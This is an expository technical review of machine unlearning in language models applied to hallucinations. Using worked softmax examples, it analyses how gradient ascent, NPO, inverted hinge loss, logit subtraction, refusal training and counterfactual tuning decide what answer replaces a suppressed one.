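# Unlearning hallucinations: the choice between lost ability and new fabrications

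## What unlearning is, and the two ways it can fail on a wrong answer

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model, or the way it runs, so that it no longer produces specified content, without retraining it from scratch. In language models, it is usually used to remove private details at a person's request or copied text after a publisher objects. A smaller body of work tries the same methods on false answers. In both cases, training a model to stop giving one answer doesn't necessarily determine what it says instead, and the new answer can be false and just as confident. Stronger training may prevent this but damage abilities that were meant to be kept.

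A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. The probabilities always add up to one, so there is no option to leave the next token blank. After the words "the author was born in", the likeliest continuation will usually be the name of a place, even if the training text never mentioned the author.

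The result can be a hallucination. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for output that is fluent and plausible but wrong, unsupported by the input or made up. It attributes hallucinations partly to false and contradictory claims in the training text and partly to next-token prediction, which rewards fluency more directly than truth. A model also builds on its own earlier tokens, so a small error early in an answer can grow.

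### Forget set, retain set and the usual objective

Unlearning starts by dividing the data into a forget set, the examples whose content should be removed, and a retain set, the examples on which behaviour should stay the same. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, uses as its reference a model trained on the retain set alone, called the retain-only model. Because training involves chance, the survey defines exact unlearning as producing the same distribution of possible parameters as that fresh training run. Under this definition, matching the retain-only model's answers on a finite list of prompts is not enough.

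Retraining a large model for every request is generally infeasible, so *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal more loosely, as a model that no longer memorises the content of the forget set and preserves all other content. The model's utility is how well it still does everything outside the target.

Most methods that work by further training turn this goal into one number to minimise:

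total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model becomes less likely to produce the forget-set answers. In gradient ascent, the crudest version, this loss is the ordinary prediction error with its sign reversed. The retain loss falls as the model does better on the retain set, or stays closer to its old behaviour there. The weight λ sets the balance between forgetting and preservation.

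Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) call this objective underspecified in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, which studies models that take images as well as text. Suppose the forget set contains a question about an author's birthplace. The forget loss falls when the listed answer becomes less probable, and the retain loss concerns other questions. The model can therefore meet the combined objective equally well by naming another city, admitting ignorance or producing a string of noise.

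Some methods specify what the model should say in place of the removed answer. Refusal training fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know" or something similar, while counterfactual tuning trains it to give an invented answer. A model trained to refuse may still know the answer, as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) also found. Chen and colleagues describe models that decline an open question but still pick the removed answer from a multiple-choice list.

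Their own standard, "honest ignorance", is stricter. On a forced-choice test, the model should stop ranking the removed answer first without always ranking it last, since the answer would then be easy to recover by picking the lowest-ranked option. The model should also respond that it lacks the information, but only to questions it has unlearned.

### Five answers to one question

*Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of what a model can output once training has suppressed an answer. The paper puts the question "Where was author Evelyn Desmet born?" to several unlearned versions of one model. Desmet comes from TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers can use it to teach a model facts it cannot have met elsewhere and then try to remove them. In TOFU, Desmet was born in Brussels.

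| Outcome | Answer | How the model came to give it |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | "Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels, Belgium." | The original answer, before unlearning |
| Abstention | "Nobody knows." | Attention shifting, the method of Tan and colleagues, which weakens the model's attention to fact-bearing words |
| Replacement fabrication | "Evelyn Desmet was born in London, England." | Subtraction of the scores of a helper model trained on the forget set |
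| Leak | "Evelyn Desmet is a Belgian author" (after a broken first line) | A loss that penalises the target words and promotes likely substitutes, plus a retain loss |
| Garbled text | "Des nobody, a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth, and evelyn" | Gradient ascent plus a retain loss |

The categories are less clear-cut than a table suggests. "Nobody knows" is, strictly, a false claim about everybody in the world of TOFU, but it counts as an abstention because it offers no birthplace. The leak reveals the country but not the city. The London answer is the most worrying because its wording matches the original except for the place names, so a reader who never saw the original has no reason to doubt it.

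Tan and colleagues had GPT-4 check outputs for two of these outcomes, the leak and the replacement fabrication. They call a leak a "reproduction", which is an answer that reveals the removed content openly or by implication, including in paraphrase. They call a replacement fabrication a "hallucination", which is an answer that is coherent but factually wrong and has no basis in the original data.

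*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) used finer categories to test reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Another language model judged the answers, first separating leaks from the rest, then sorting the rest into fabrications, coherent refusals and collapsed text. With 5% of the invented authors in the forget set, an 8-billion-parameter model still leaked in about three quarters of its answers after gradient ascent. Of the answers that did not leak, 94% were fabrications, 6% were collapsed text and none was a refusal. Training toward "I don't know" resulted in leaks in 68% of answers. Only an eighth of the remainder were refusals, and nearly half were collapsed text. A third method, R²MU, which scrambles the model's internal representations of the reasoning to be forgotten, produced no leaks, but the output collapsed on every question. A single forgetting score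 would rank these methods from worse to better without showing that they fail in quite different ways.

Garbled text is easy to mistake for successful unlearning. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a model just repeats the word "always" after gradient ascent. All the forgetting measures drop to their minimum, as they would after perfect forgetting, yet the model gives the same output to retain-set questions. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) documents a milder case, in which the damage is limited to the forget set. Across 400 forget-set questions, no configuration refused, and the output degenerated instead. The score rewards any output that fails to reproduce the old answer, including noise, and the best-scoring setting was not the most coherent one.

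Whether noise is worse than a fluent falsehood depends on who reads it. *BLADE* (2026), whose method sometimes produces non-linguistic tokens on forget-set questions, argues that for private, copyrighted or hazardous material a plausible wrong answer can be worse than noise, because it may mislead people while noise is obviously meaningless. The argument favors BLADE's own method, but it seems right as long as the noise stays within the forget set. Once the noise spreads to other questions, as in the "always" example, it is a loss of utility and the comparison no longer holds.

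### How the dilemma reached the removal of errors

The question of what should replace a removed answer came up before the problem had a name. In *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a framework for removing harmful, outdated and hallucinated answers. A scoring model identifies the bad answers. Training then moves the language model away from them and toward the average of ordinary, acceptable output, while another term in the training objective keeps its behaviour on normal questions close to the original.

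One example from Chen and colleagues is a question about whether Henri Leconte or Jonathan Stark won more Grand Slam tennis titles. The original model credited Leconte with eleven and Stark with none. Any record of the sport gives the correct answer, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a correct response is always available for a hallucination. Yet they replace the mistake with neutral replies such as "I don't know". They say they chose these replies because someone would otherwise have to collect and annotate a correct response for every question. Their stated aim is to erase wrong responses first and supply accurate ones afterwards, but the method does only the first.

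In October 2025, Tan and colleagues described a dilemma in unlearning for privacy. The people whose data went into a model want no trace of it in the model's answers, while the company running the model wants to keep its general abilities intact. Aggressive unlearning, typically by gradient ascent, serves the data owners but degrades the model, especially on knowledge similar to the target. Conservative unlearning makes the target words less likely and steers the model toward substitutes, often by altering the raw scores from which it computes its probabilities. This preserves performance but risks hallucination. In their example, a method that steers the model from "physicist" toward "artist" in the sentence "Einstein was a physicist" may produce "scientist", which still leaks the fact, or "dancer", which is a new error.

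In May 2026 Spracklen and colleagues applied this to removing errors, with the stated goal of factual accuracy rather than privacy or compliance. They study package hallucination, in which a model that writes code recommends installing a software package that does not exist. An attacker can then register the invented name and publish malicious code under it. The researchers restate the dilemma that aggressive unlearning harms utility, while conservative unlearning leaves the model "fluently filling the gap with new fabrications".

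Tan and colleagues wrote that conservative strategies *risk* hallucinated responses, but the later version presents the fabrications as certain. Tan and colleagues' evidence also came from deleting facts that were correct in their own data, rather than errors. The dilemma was first applied to errors as an analogy in a background section. The analogy is reasonable, but Spracklen and colleagues' own measurements test it only for package names.

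### Deleting a true fact and removing an error

The Desmet question shows what the analogy leaves out. Suppose the model had originally answered London, and someone wanted to remove that mistake. Brussels, the answer that unlearning was meant to hide before, is now the answer we want. The old mistake would leak if the model called Desmet an English author, and a new fabrication would replace it if the model answered Paris.

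The ranking of outcomes changes when the removed answer is an error. If the removed fact is true and private, declining to answer is a good result, arguably the best, and even a fabrication keeps the fact private, though it misleads the reader. If the removed answer is an error, declining to answer is second best, because a true answer may exist that the model hasn't given. A fabrication only replaces one wrong birthplace with another, and may be worse than the first error if somebody had already noticed that one and put a warning on it. A test that checks only whether the model has stopped answering "London" would count "Brussels", "Paris" and "I don't know" as equal successes.

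Tan and colleagues' dilemma involves two parties, but unlearning a wrong answer also differs in that it affects only one, the user. Someone who requests deletion may have a right to it even if it makes the model less helpful, but nobody has a comparable right to the removal of a wrong birthplace. The user misled by the error also suffers if unlearning makes the model worse at other things, so the two harms can be weighed against each other, and unlearning has to be compared with other ways of fixing the error.

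The obvious alternative to unlearning a wrong answer is to teach the model the right one. Qiu and colleagues distinguish model editing, which works toward a predefined target answer, from unlearning, which removes information without necessarily replacing it. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use a model's hallucinations to locate what it should unlearn. They note that choosing accurate content for removal requires a policy or a record of where the content came from, whereas missing knowledge may call for correction. Even so, their training objective lowers the probability of the unsupported words and holds other behaviour steady, without specifying replacements. Tan and colleagues warn that attention shifting may be poorly suited to updating facts because it steers the model toward refusals and minimal replies.

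If the right answer is available, there seems to be little reason to unlearn the wrong one without also teaching the right one. Unlearning makes more sense when the right answers are unknown or too expensive to obtain, and when there are too many errors to correct one by one. Spracklen and colleagues argue that invented package names are too numerous to correct this way. Standard unlearning assumes a finite forget set that is known in advance, but nobody can list beforehand all the prompts that will lead a model to invent a package name, or all the names it will invent. Both also change as training changes the model's parameters, so their method has to look for new errors during training.

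The retain-only model is also a less reliable standard for errors. It makes sense for a private record, because it is the model that would exist if the record had never been in the training data. Tan and colleagues already doubt it as a standard where hallucination matters, since a refusal may be preferable to whatever the retrained model would answer. A model that never read about Desmet would still rank some city as the most likely birthplace. With errors, there may also be nothing to leave out of the retraining. Xu and colleagues point out that the facts a request targets may derive from unknown records. A hallucinated birthplace may not derive from any record, if no document ever placed Desmet in London.

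### What "aggressive" and "conservative" describe

Tan and colleagues use "aggressive" and "conservative" to describe how directly a method changes the model's internal representations, not how much damage it does. Aggressive methods push the model directly away from the target content. Conservative methods make the target answer less likely and let, or help, a fluent alternative take its place. Tan and colleagues classify attention shifting as a controlled form of aggressive unlearning and report that it loses very little utility, which would be a contradiction if "aggressive" meant harmful. Spracklen and colleagues' summary confuses the mechanism with the damage by describing aggressive unlearning as the kind that harms utility.

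Early evidence is mixed on whether the labels predict the damage. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, gradient ascent with a retain loss left accuracy on general knowledge at 0.67, against 0.50 for the helper-model method that they class as conservative. In Maccoby and Wang's experiment, gradient ascent lowered utility only from 0.787 to 0.766, and when the model did not leak the target content, it mostly fabricated, which is the failure expected of conservative methods under the dilemma. Their version applied the loss only to the chain of thought and left most of the target content in place, so the unlearning may just have been weak.

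The amount to be forgotten and the setting appear to matter at least as much as the type of method. Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent with a retain loss on TOFU and measured a utility of 0.67 with 1% of the authors in the forget set, zero with 5%, and 0.56 with 10%. With refusal training, which sounds like the mildest option, utility was 0.67, zero, and 0.06 on the same three sets. These are baselines in a paper that promotes a rival method, and Zhang and colleagues may not have tuned them carefully. Even so, the damage from each method ranged from moderate to total across the three sets.

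## Where the training objectives send the probability

An objective that specifies only which answer to remove still changes the probability of every other answer, because the probabilities must add up to one. Its formula shows roughly where the lost probability goes, so researchers can predict what a model will say instead of "Brussels" before running an experiment.

### A worked example

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds against any other token by e.

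Suppose a model is asked where Evelyn Desmet was born and assigns probability 0.70 to Brussels, 0.12 to London, 0.08 to Paris and 0.02 to "I don't know". All other answers, treated here as one option, share the remaining 0.08. The numbers are made up, and each answer counts as a single token for now.

A very simple unlearning method would cut the probability of Brussels to 0.01 and scale up every other answer in proportion. London then gets about 0.40 and "I don't know" about 0.07. London becomes the most likely answer only because it was already six times as probable as "I don't know". *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes a method by Russinovich and colleagues designed to produce nearly this result by training the model toward its original distribution with the target token removed.

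Gradient ascent, which minimises log p(target), does something less neutral. The effect on each logit z comes from the derivative, which Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, use to criticise the method:

∂ log p(target) / ∂ z(target) = 1 − p(target)

∂ log p(target) / ∂ z(other) = −p(other)

A training step of size η against this gradient lowers the target's logit by η × (1 − p(target)) and raises each of the other logits by η × p(other), so the logits of more likely alternatives rise more.

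A step of size 5 lowers the logit of Brussels by 1.5, and raises that of London by 0.6 and that of "I don't know" by 0.1. After softmax, the probabilities are 0.25 for Brussels, 0.34 for London and 0.035 for "I don't know". Abstention has become slightly more likely, but London has gone from 6 times as likely as abstention to about 9.9 times as likely.

| | Brussels | London | Paris | "I don't know" | All others | London's lead over "I don't know" |
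|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 6 times |
| Brussels cut to 0.01, the others rescaled | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 6 times |
| One step of gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.035 | 0.19 | 9.9 times |
| Two steps | 0.002 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.16 | 46 times |
| Three steps | under 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.02 | under 0.001 | 0.02 | about 1,150 times |

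A step of 5 is very large, but smaller steps produce the same pattern. Five steps of size 1 bring Brussels to 0.06, London to 0.51 and "I don't know" to 0.029. In general, a step of size η multiplies the ratio of a more probable unnamed answer to a less probable one by e raised to η times the difference in their probabilities. This factor is always greater than 1, so in this simple setting gradient ascent can never change the order of the unnamed answers.

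### When the same step corrects the model

Now suppose Desmet was actually born in London, and Brussels is a mistake somebody wants to remove. None of the numbers change. After one step, the model's most likely answer is London, which is now correct, and after three steps London has nearly all the probability.

The outcome therefore depends on the runner-up, the answer the model ranked highest apart from the target. Gradient ascent corrects an error if the runner-up is true. It produces abstention if the runner-up is "I don't know", and a new fabrication if it is another false answer. The runner-up may also restate the target in different words, because the loss acts on tokens and not on facts. Tan and colleagues' "scientist" in place of "physicist" is an example.

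Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, give an example that seems to show two of these outcomes in turn. They ran gradient ascent on a document about Isaac Newton, with a retain loss. After five passes through the data, the model said that it lacked the ability to know the birth details of historical figures. Nobody had trained it to give that reply, but chat models have already learned to apologise and decline, which is probably why a refusal ranked high among its alternatives. After ten passes, it answered "Sorry" and then repeated "Christmas", which came from the removed answer (Newton was born on Christmas Day).

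The condition is mainly useful for a large set of errors, where checking the runner-up on a sample of questions would give an estimate of how often gradient ascent will correct the model and how often it will replace one error with another. It is of little use for a single error, because anyone who can check the runner-up could supply the right answer instead.

### Longer answers and shared weights

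Real answers have several tokens. Gradient ascent lowers the summed log-probability of all of them (*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, 2026), so training against "Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels, Belgium" also pushes down "was" and the comma. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) criticises methods that treat all tokens alike for putting as much pressure on punctuation as on the words that carry the fact, and for disturbing meaningful words unrelated to it.

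Whether a model abstains depends mostly on its first token, which is either "I" or "Evelyn". Once it has written "Evelyn Desmet was born in", nearly all the remaining alternatives are places, so lowering the probability of "Brussels" at that point mostly raises the probability of other places. The worked example therefore probably overstates how much probability moves to "I don't know".

A more basic complication is that training doesn't adjust logits one by one. It adjusts weights, which all tokens and all prompts share. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe how one training step on prompt u changes the model's predictions on prompt o:

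change in log-probabilities on o ≈ −η × A × K × G

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the trained prompt, as derived above for gradient ascent. K measures how strongly a weight change made for u moves the logits on o. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The worked example holds exactly when training updates only the model's last layer. In that case K multiplies the step size by a constant.

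In a full network, K also mixes tokens. Training against Brussels can also lower the probability of Antwerp or London if the model represents the cities in similar ways, and the runner-up can fall behind other answers. Ren and Sutherland saw a similar effect in their experiments, where rephrased versions of a rejected answer lost probability although the model never trained on them. The logit calculation is best read as the default outcome, which similarity between answers can change.

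### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), not unlearning. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one and lower that of the rejected one. Researchers had noticed that long DPO training made even the preferred answers less likely, and Ren and Sutherland wanted to know where the probability had gone.

Ren and Sutherland trace it to the downward push on the rejected answer, which is a form of gradient ascent. Using a simple classifier with a softmax output, they prove that the target always loses probability and the most likely of the other options always gains. What happens to the remaining options depends on the starting distribution. If all options start equally likely, the remaining ones gain equally. If one option dominates, all the others lose probability to it. They call this the squeezing effect.

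The effect is worst when the target is already unlikely. In a demonstration with 50 classes, the classifier gave most of its probability to classes 5 to 11. Pushing down class 11, the most likely class, moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10. The researchers then started again and pushed down class 42, which had a probability of roughly 0.00001. Class 11 rose sharply and every other class fell, including 6, 9 and 10. Class 42 had almost no probability to lose, so nearly all of class 11's gain came from the other classes.

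The worked example goes through both stages. In the first step, Brussels still has a high probability, and all the alternatives gain as it falls. By the third step, Brussels has almost no probability left, and London's gain comes from Paris, the other answers and "I don't know". Unlearning usually starts in the milder stage because the forget set tends to contain answers that the model favours. It enters the severe stage if training continues after the target has lost almost all its probability.

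Gradient ascent raises the logit of every token except the one being unlearned, but by very different amounts, so a token whose logit rises only slightly can end up less probable than before. This corrects one of Cha and colleagues' criticisms, that gradient ascent indiscriminately raises the probability of all other tokens.

Ren and Sutherland also tested the effect in language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Over eight passes through the training data with DPO, almost every answer they tracked became less likely. The exception was the sequence of the model's own top-ranked tokens, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the answers it trained on by less, from −130 to −90. The squeezing was weaker when they first trained a model on the rejected answers as well, so that DPO would push down likely answers instead of unlikely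 ones. This result supports the explanation, although DPO pairs each downward push with an upward one, while plain gradient ascent only pushes down. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer treatment of the theory, lists machine unlearning among the settings where such negative gradients occur.

Later work disagrees somewhat about the cause of squeezing. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to prediction errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes it to training that pushes the rejected answer's probability down too strongly when that answer is already easy to reject. The second explanation implies that limiting this push should help and that negative examples are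 not a problem in themselves.

### Why gradient ascent can destroy a model

Gradient ascent has no such limit. As the target's probability approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the loss can always fall further. The push against the target also grows as its probability falls, because it is proportional to 1 − p(target). It is 0.30 when Brussels has probability 0.70 and almost 1 when Brussels has almost no probability left.

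In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for a simple two-class model with few, nearly unrelated forget examples. In that model, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting values by a distance that grows in proportion to the number of steps. In their experiments on TOFU, with 1% of the benchmark's fictitious authors in the forget set, gradient ascent reached its best forgetting score at the sixth step and then deteriorated rapidly. Stopping early can avoid the collapse, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

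In an earlier experiment, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied gradient ascent to harmful answers in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. After about 200 batches, the loss on those answers had passed 60, far above the roughly 11 per token that guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give. The model still wrote harmful replies at that point. After about 1,000 batches it produced nothing but whitespace, and in another run it wrote nonsense in reply to ordinary questions as well as harmful ones.

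The logit calculation for a single question predicts that the model will say "London" with ever greater confidence, not that it will output whitespace. The whitespace presumably comes from the shared weights. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength on every token of every forget-set answer, and the changes carry over to other positions and prompts until the model can no longer build a sentence. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing itself encourages repetition, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens tends to repeat them. So gradient ascent may produce fabrications first and noise later, in which case a test run only at the end of training would miss the fabrications.

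Yao and colleagues wrote that they had only bad answers to learn from, and so had no information about what a desirable output would look like. They therefore accepted nonsense as a success on harmful prompts, and argued that no answer is better than an incorrect one.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is Zhang, Lin and colleagues' remedy for the collapse. They take the DPO loss and drop the preferred answer. If p is the target's current probability, p₀ its probability before unlearning and β a setting chosen by the researcher, then

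NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start p equals p₀, so W is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. As the target becomes less likely, W shrinks toward zero. In the two-class model, the distance the parameters move is now proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. A β close to zero keeps W near 1, which makes NPO behave like gradient ascent.

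In the worked example, with β set to 1, the first step again gives London 0.34 and "I don't know" 0.035. The weight W then drops to 0.52 before the second step and 0.06 before the third. After three steps, London has 0.58, Brussels 0.015 and "I don't know" 0.022, whereas gradient ascent had already raised London to 0.96. The falling weight makes the shift toward London smaller but doesn't reverse it, and London still becomes about 26 times as likely as "I don't know".

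A model trained with NPO should therefore stay fluent and give its second most likely answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report roughly this on TOFU when they combine NPO with a retain loss, where the outputs had "similar templates but incorrect entities". They consider this a good result, because a model that had never read about TOFU's fictional authors would also guess. Tan and colleagues class NPO as aggressive, but judging by its formula, it should fail in the way they associate with conservative methods.

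The weight depends on the target's probability relative to its starting value, so an answer that was improbable from the beginning still gets the full push at first. A forget set of errors the model seldom makes would expose the model to the severe form of squeezing, at least in the early steps.

### Promoting the runner-up on purpose

Cha and colleagues take a different route with the inverted hinge loss:

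inverted hinge loss = 1 + p(target) − p(runner-up)

The loss falls when the target becomes less likely and when the runner-up becomes more likely. Writing a for the target's probability and b for the runner-up's, a step of size η changes the logits as follows:

- the target's logit falls by η × a × (1 − a + b)
- the runner-up's logit rises by η × b × (1 + a − b)
- any other logit changes by η × p(other) × (a − b), so it rises while the target leads and falls once the runner-up has overtaken it

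(Cha and colleagues print an extra −1 in the derivative for the other tokens, which contradicts their own description of it. The version here comes from differentiating the loss.)

After one step of size 5, the probabilities are 0.23 for Brussels, 0.45 for London and 0.031 for "I don't know". London is now about 15 times as likely as abstention, compared with 9.9 times under gradient ascent. A second step raises London's probability to 0.88. The loss always lies between 0 and 2, and the changes shrink as London's probability approaches 1, so this objective should do less damage than gradient ascent.

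Cha and colleagues designed the loss to replace each unwanted token with the next most likely one, because this keeps the text fluent. That may be acceptable for removing private data. But when the goal is to remove errors, whether the replacement is true matters more than under any other objective here, because the model becomes nearly as confident in the replacement as it can be.

### Subtracting an assistant model's scores

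Ji and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and alter how it runs. Their method, Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), trains a small assistant model to remember the forget set and to know nothing else. When the system answers a question, it computes

new logit = original logit − α × assistant's logit

where α sets the strength of forgetting. In terms of probabilities, this divides each answer's original probability by the assistant's probability for the same answer, raised to the power α, and rescales the results to add up to one.

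Suppose the assistant gives Brussels 0.96 and each of the other four options 0.01, and α is 1. Brussels falls to 0.02, while London rises to 0.39 and "I don't know" to 0.065. This is almost the same as the rescaling at the start of the section, and London is still six times as likely as abstention. ULD leaves that ratio unchanged when the assistant gives the other options equal probability. The model that answered "London, England" in Tan and colleagues' comparison used ULD.

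Small differences in the assistant's probabilities can change the result. If the assistant gave London 0.06 and "I don't know" 0.01, the two answers would end up equally likely. An odd answer can also become the most likely one because the assistant gives it almost no probability. To reduce this risk, Ji and colleagues optionally train the assistant to spread probability evenly on documents with false information about the target, which should keep its scores for wrong answers flat.

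Their Newton example shows what can replace the forgotten answer. As the assistant's training went on, the combined model first misspelled Newton's birthplace, then generated the claim that he "was never born", and finally the claim that he was a fictional character who never existed. Ji and colleagues mark the last answer as successful forgetting. The model's answers stayed correct throughout for the birthplaces of Aristotle, who was in the retain set, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who wasn't. ULD can protect other answers because an assistant that has no information about Hinton gives every option the same score, and subtracting the same amount from every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

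### Naming the replacement

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, write the objectives of refusal training and counterfactual tuning in the same form:

refusal loss = −log p(refusal | question)

counterfactual loss = −log p(substitute | question)

These are ordinary training losses, so the logit changes have the opposite sign from gradient ascent. The named answer's logit rises by η × (1 − p(named)), and every other logit falls by η × p(other), so the logits of the most likely alternatives fall the most. These changes shrink as p(named) approaches 1, and the loss can't go below zero.

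One step of size 5 toward "I don't know" raises that answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.93, while London drops to 0.02 and Brussels to 0.007. Refusal training is the only objective here that predictably leads to abstention when the model didn't already favour it.

The weakness is treating each answer as one token. Training on "I don't know" mainly changes how the reply begins. It may barely change the probabilities after "Evelyn Desmet was born in", so Brussels can still be the most likely next word if a prompt gets the model past the opening words. This would explain why some models decline an open question but pick the removed answer from a list. *Unlearners Can Lie* reports preliminary experiments in which refusal training tended to create a superficial link between certain trigger patterns and the words "I don't know", which often failed when the question was reworded.

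The refusal can also spread to questions outside the forget set. Ren and Sutherland observed that ordinary fine-tuning on one question's answer also makes that answer more likely for other questions, and they suggest that this is one cause of hallucination. Refusal training uses the same short reply for every forget-set question, so the spread should be especially strong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw models trained this way answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

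In counterfactual tuning, a step of size 5 toward Paris raises the probability of Paris from 0.08 to 0.98 and leaves "I don't know" at 0.002. Researchers intend this fabrication, and the same formula would make an ordinary correction if the answer they supplied were true. They must also supply the answer consistently. Ye and colleagues describe training sets in which the novelist Stephen King is born in Beijing in some passages and in Tokyo in others. With equal numbers of each, the loss is lowest when the model gives each city a probability of one half. Ye and colleagues also measured hallucination spillover, a rise in false answers on unrelated subjects.

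### What the retain loss can and can't do

According to *Learning What to Forget* (2026), the retain loss is typically either the ordinary prediction error or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's. If lowering the probability of "Brussels" also disturbs what the model says about Aristotle, the retain loss rises, and its gradient pushes the answer about Aristotle back.

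It can only do this for questions it covers or that the model handles similarly. In Ji and colleagues' gradient ascent run, the model still answered correctly about Aristotle after five epochs but already claimed not to know about Hinton. The retain loss can't bound the total loss either. It never falls below zero, but the gradient ascent loss can fall without limit, so the total has no minimum at any fixed weight on the retain loss.

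The retain loss affects the answer about Desmet only indirectly, because it concerns other questions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that raising its weight from 0 to 2 alongside NPO improved both utility and the forgetting score, which measures similarity to a retain-only model. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the particular facts. If so, adding a retain loss may turn noise into fluent falsehoods. A retain set in which every question gets a confident answer would also teach the model to keep answering confidently.

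### Predictions

The table gives the probabilities from the worked example after one step of size 5, or after the subtraction for ULD. For the first four methods, the expected answer becomes a correction if the runner-up is true and a leak if it restates the target. Attention shifting is missing because it works on the model's internal attention, which these formulas don't describe.

| Method | London | "I don't know" | Expected answer in the gap | Expected effect on other questions |
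|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.34 | 0.035 | The runner-up, then garbled text if training continues | Damage that grows without limit |
| NPO | 0.34 | 0.035 | The runner-up, in a fluent sentence | Slower damage, which a retain loss can contain |
| Inverted hinge loss | 0.45 | 0.031 | The runner-up, with high confidence | Limited damage |
| ULD, with an even-handed assistant | 0.39 | 0.065 | The runner-up, or an odd answer if the assistant's scores are uneven | Little change where the assistant has no preference |
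| Refusal training | 0.02 | 0.93 | "I don't know", with the old answer possibly recoverable | Unwanted refusals |
| Counterfactual tuning toward Paris | 0.01 | 0.002 | Paris, at 0.98 | More invented answers |

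## What inspection of the network shows about the gap

The softmax derivation predicts that when an answer is suppressed, the next most likely answer will take its place, but the derivation uses invented numbers. Researchers can test this prediction by comparing a trained model's token probabilities before and after unlearning. They can also examine the internal activity that produces those probabilities, which may explain why "I don't know" so rarely ranks high among the alternatives.

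### The second choice moves up

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists the five most likely tokens in two small chat models, Llama-2-7b and Gemma-2-2b, before and after unlearning. The forget set came from KnowUnDo, a benchmark with questions about invented people's private details.

Llama initially gave several tokens substantial probability. After NPO, the original second choice had become the first, as the derivation predicts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues point out that this can still expose private information if the second choice also leads to a sensitive answer. Gradient ascent went further, pushing down one top choice after another until the probability lay on what they describe as random tokens. They call the whole process the "probability seesaw effect".

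Gemma started with a single dominant token, and unlearning spread the probability more evenly over random tokens. The formulas allow this, although it seems to contradict the squeezing effect, in which probability concentrates on the strongest alternative. Suppose Brussels had a probability of 0.99 and a hundred other answers shared the remaining 0.01 almost equally. The alternatives would differ so little that gradient ascent would favor none of them. A very confident model may have no alternative that stands out, in which case suppressing its answer could produce noise more readily than a fluent falsehood.

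The models in this analysis had mostly lost the ability to write. Xu, Zhao and colleagues inspected versions of gradient ascent and NPO that combined a retain loss with SURE, a technique that updates only the parts of the network most involved in the forget loss. GPT-4o rated the NPO version's fluency on forget-set questions at 1.11 out of 5. When asked how fans could reach a woman called Priya Gupta, it repeated the word "at". Another NPO version, with a different retain loss and no SURE, scored 4.65 for fluency, but the researchers didn't inspect it. Their token analysis therefore supports the runner-up prediction for the next token, but not for whole answers.

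### What survives in the layers

Each layer of a language model revises an internal state, which the last layer turns into token scores. Xu, Zhao and colleagues decoded the state at every layer into words. For the prompt "Carlos Rivera's mailing address is", the original model's layers produced general words such as "address" and "location", and also "Colomb", part of the stored answer (the address is in Bogotá, Colombia). After NPO, the model still produced "address" before the 20th layer, but after that it only repeated "at". It apparently still identified the kind of information requested but failed in the later layers, where the original model retrieved the answer.

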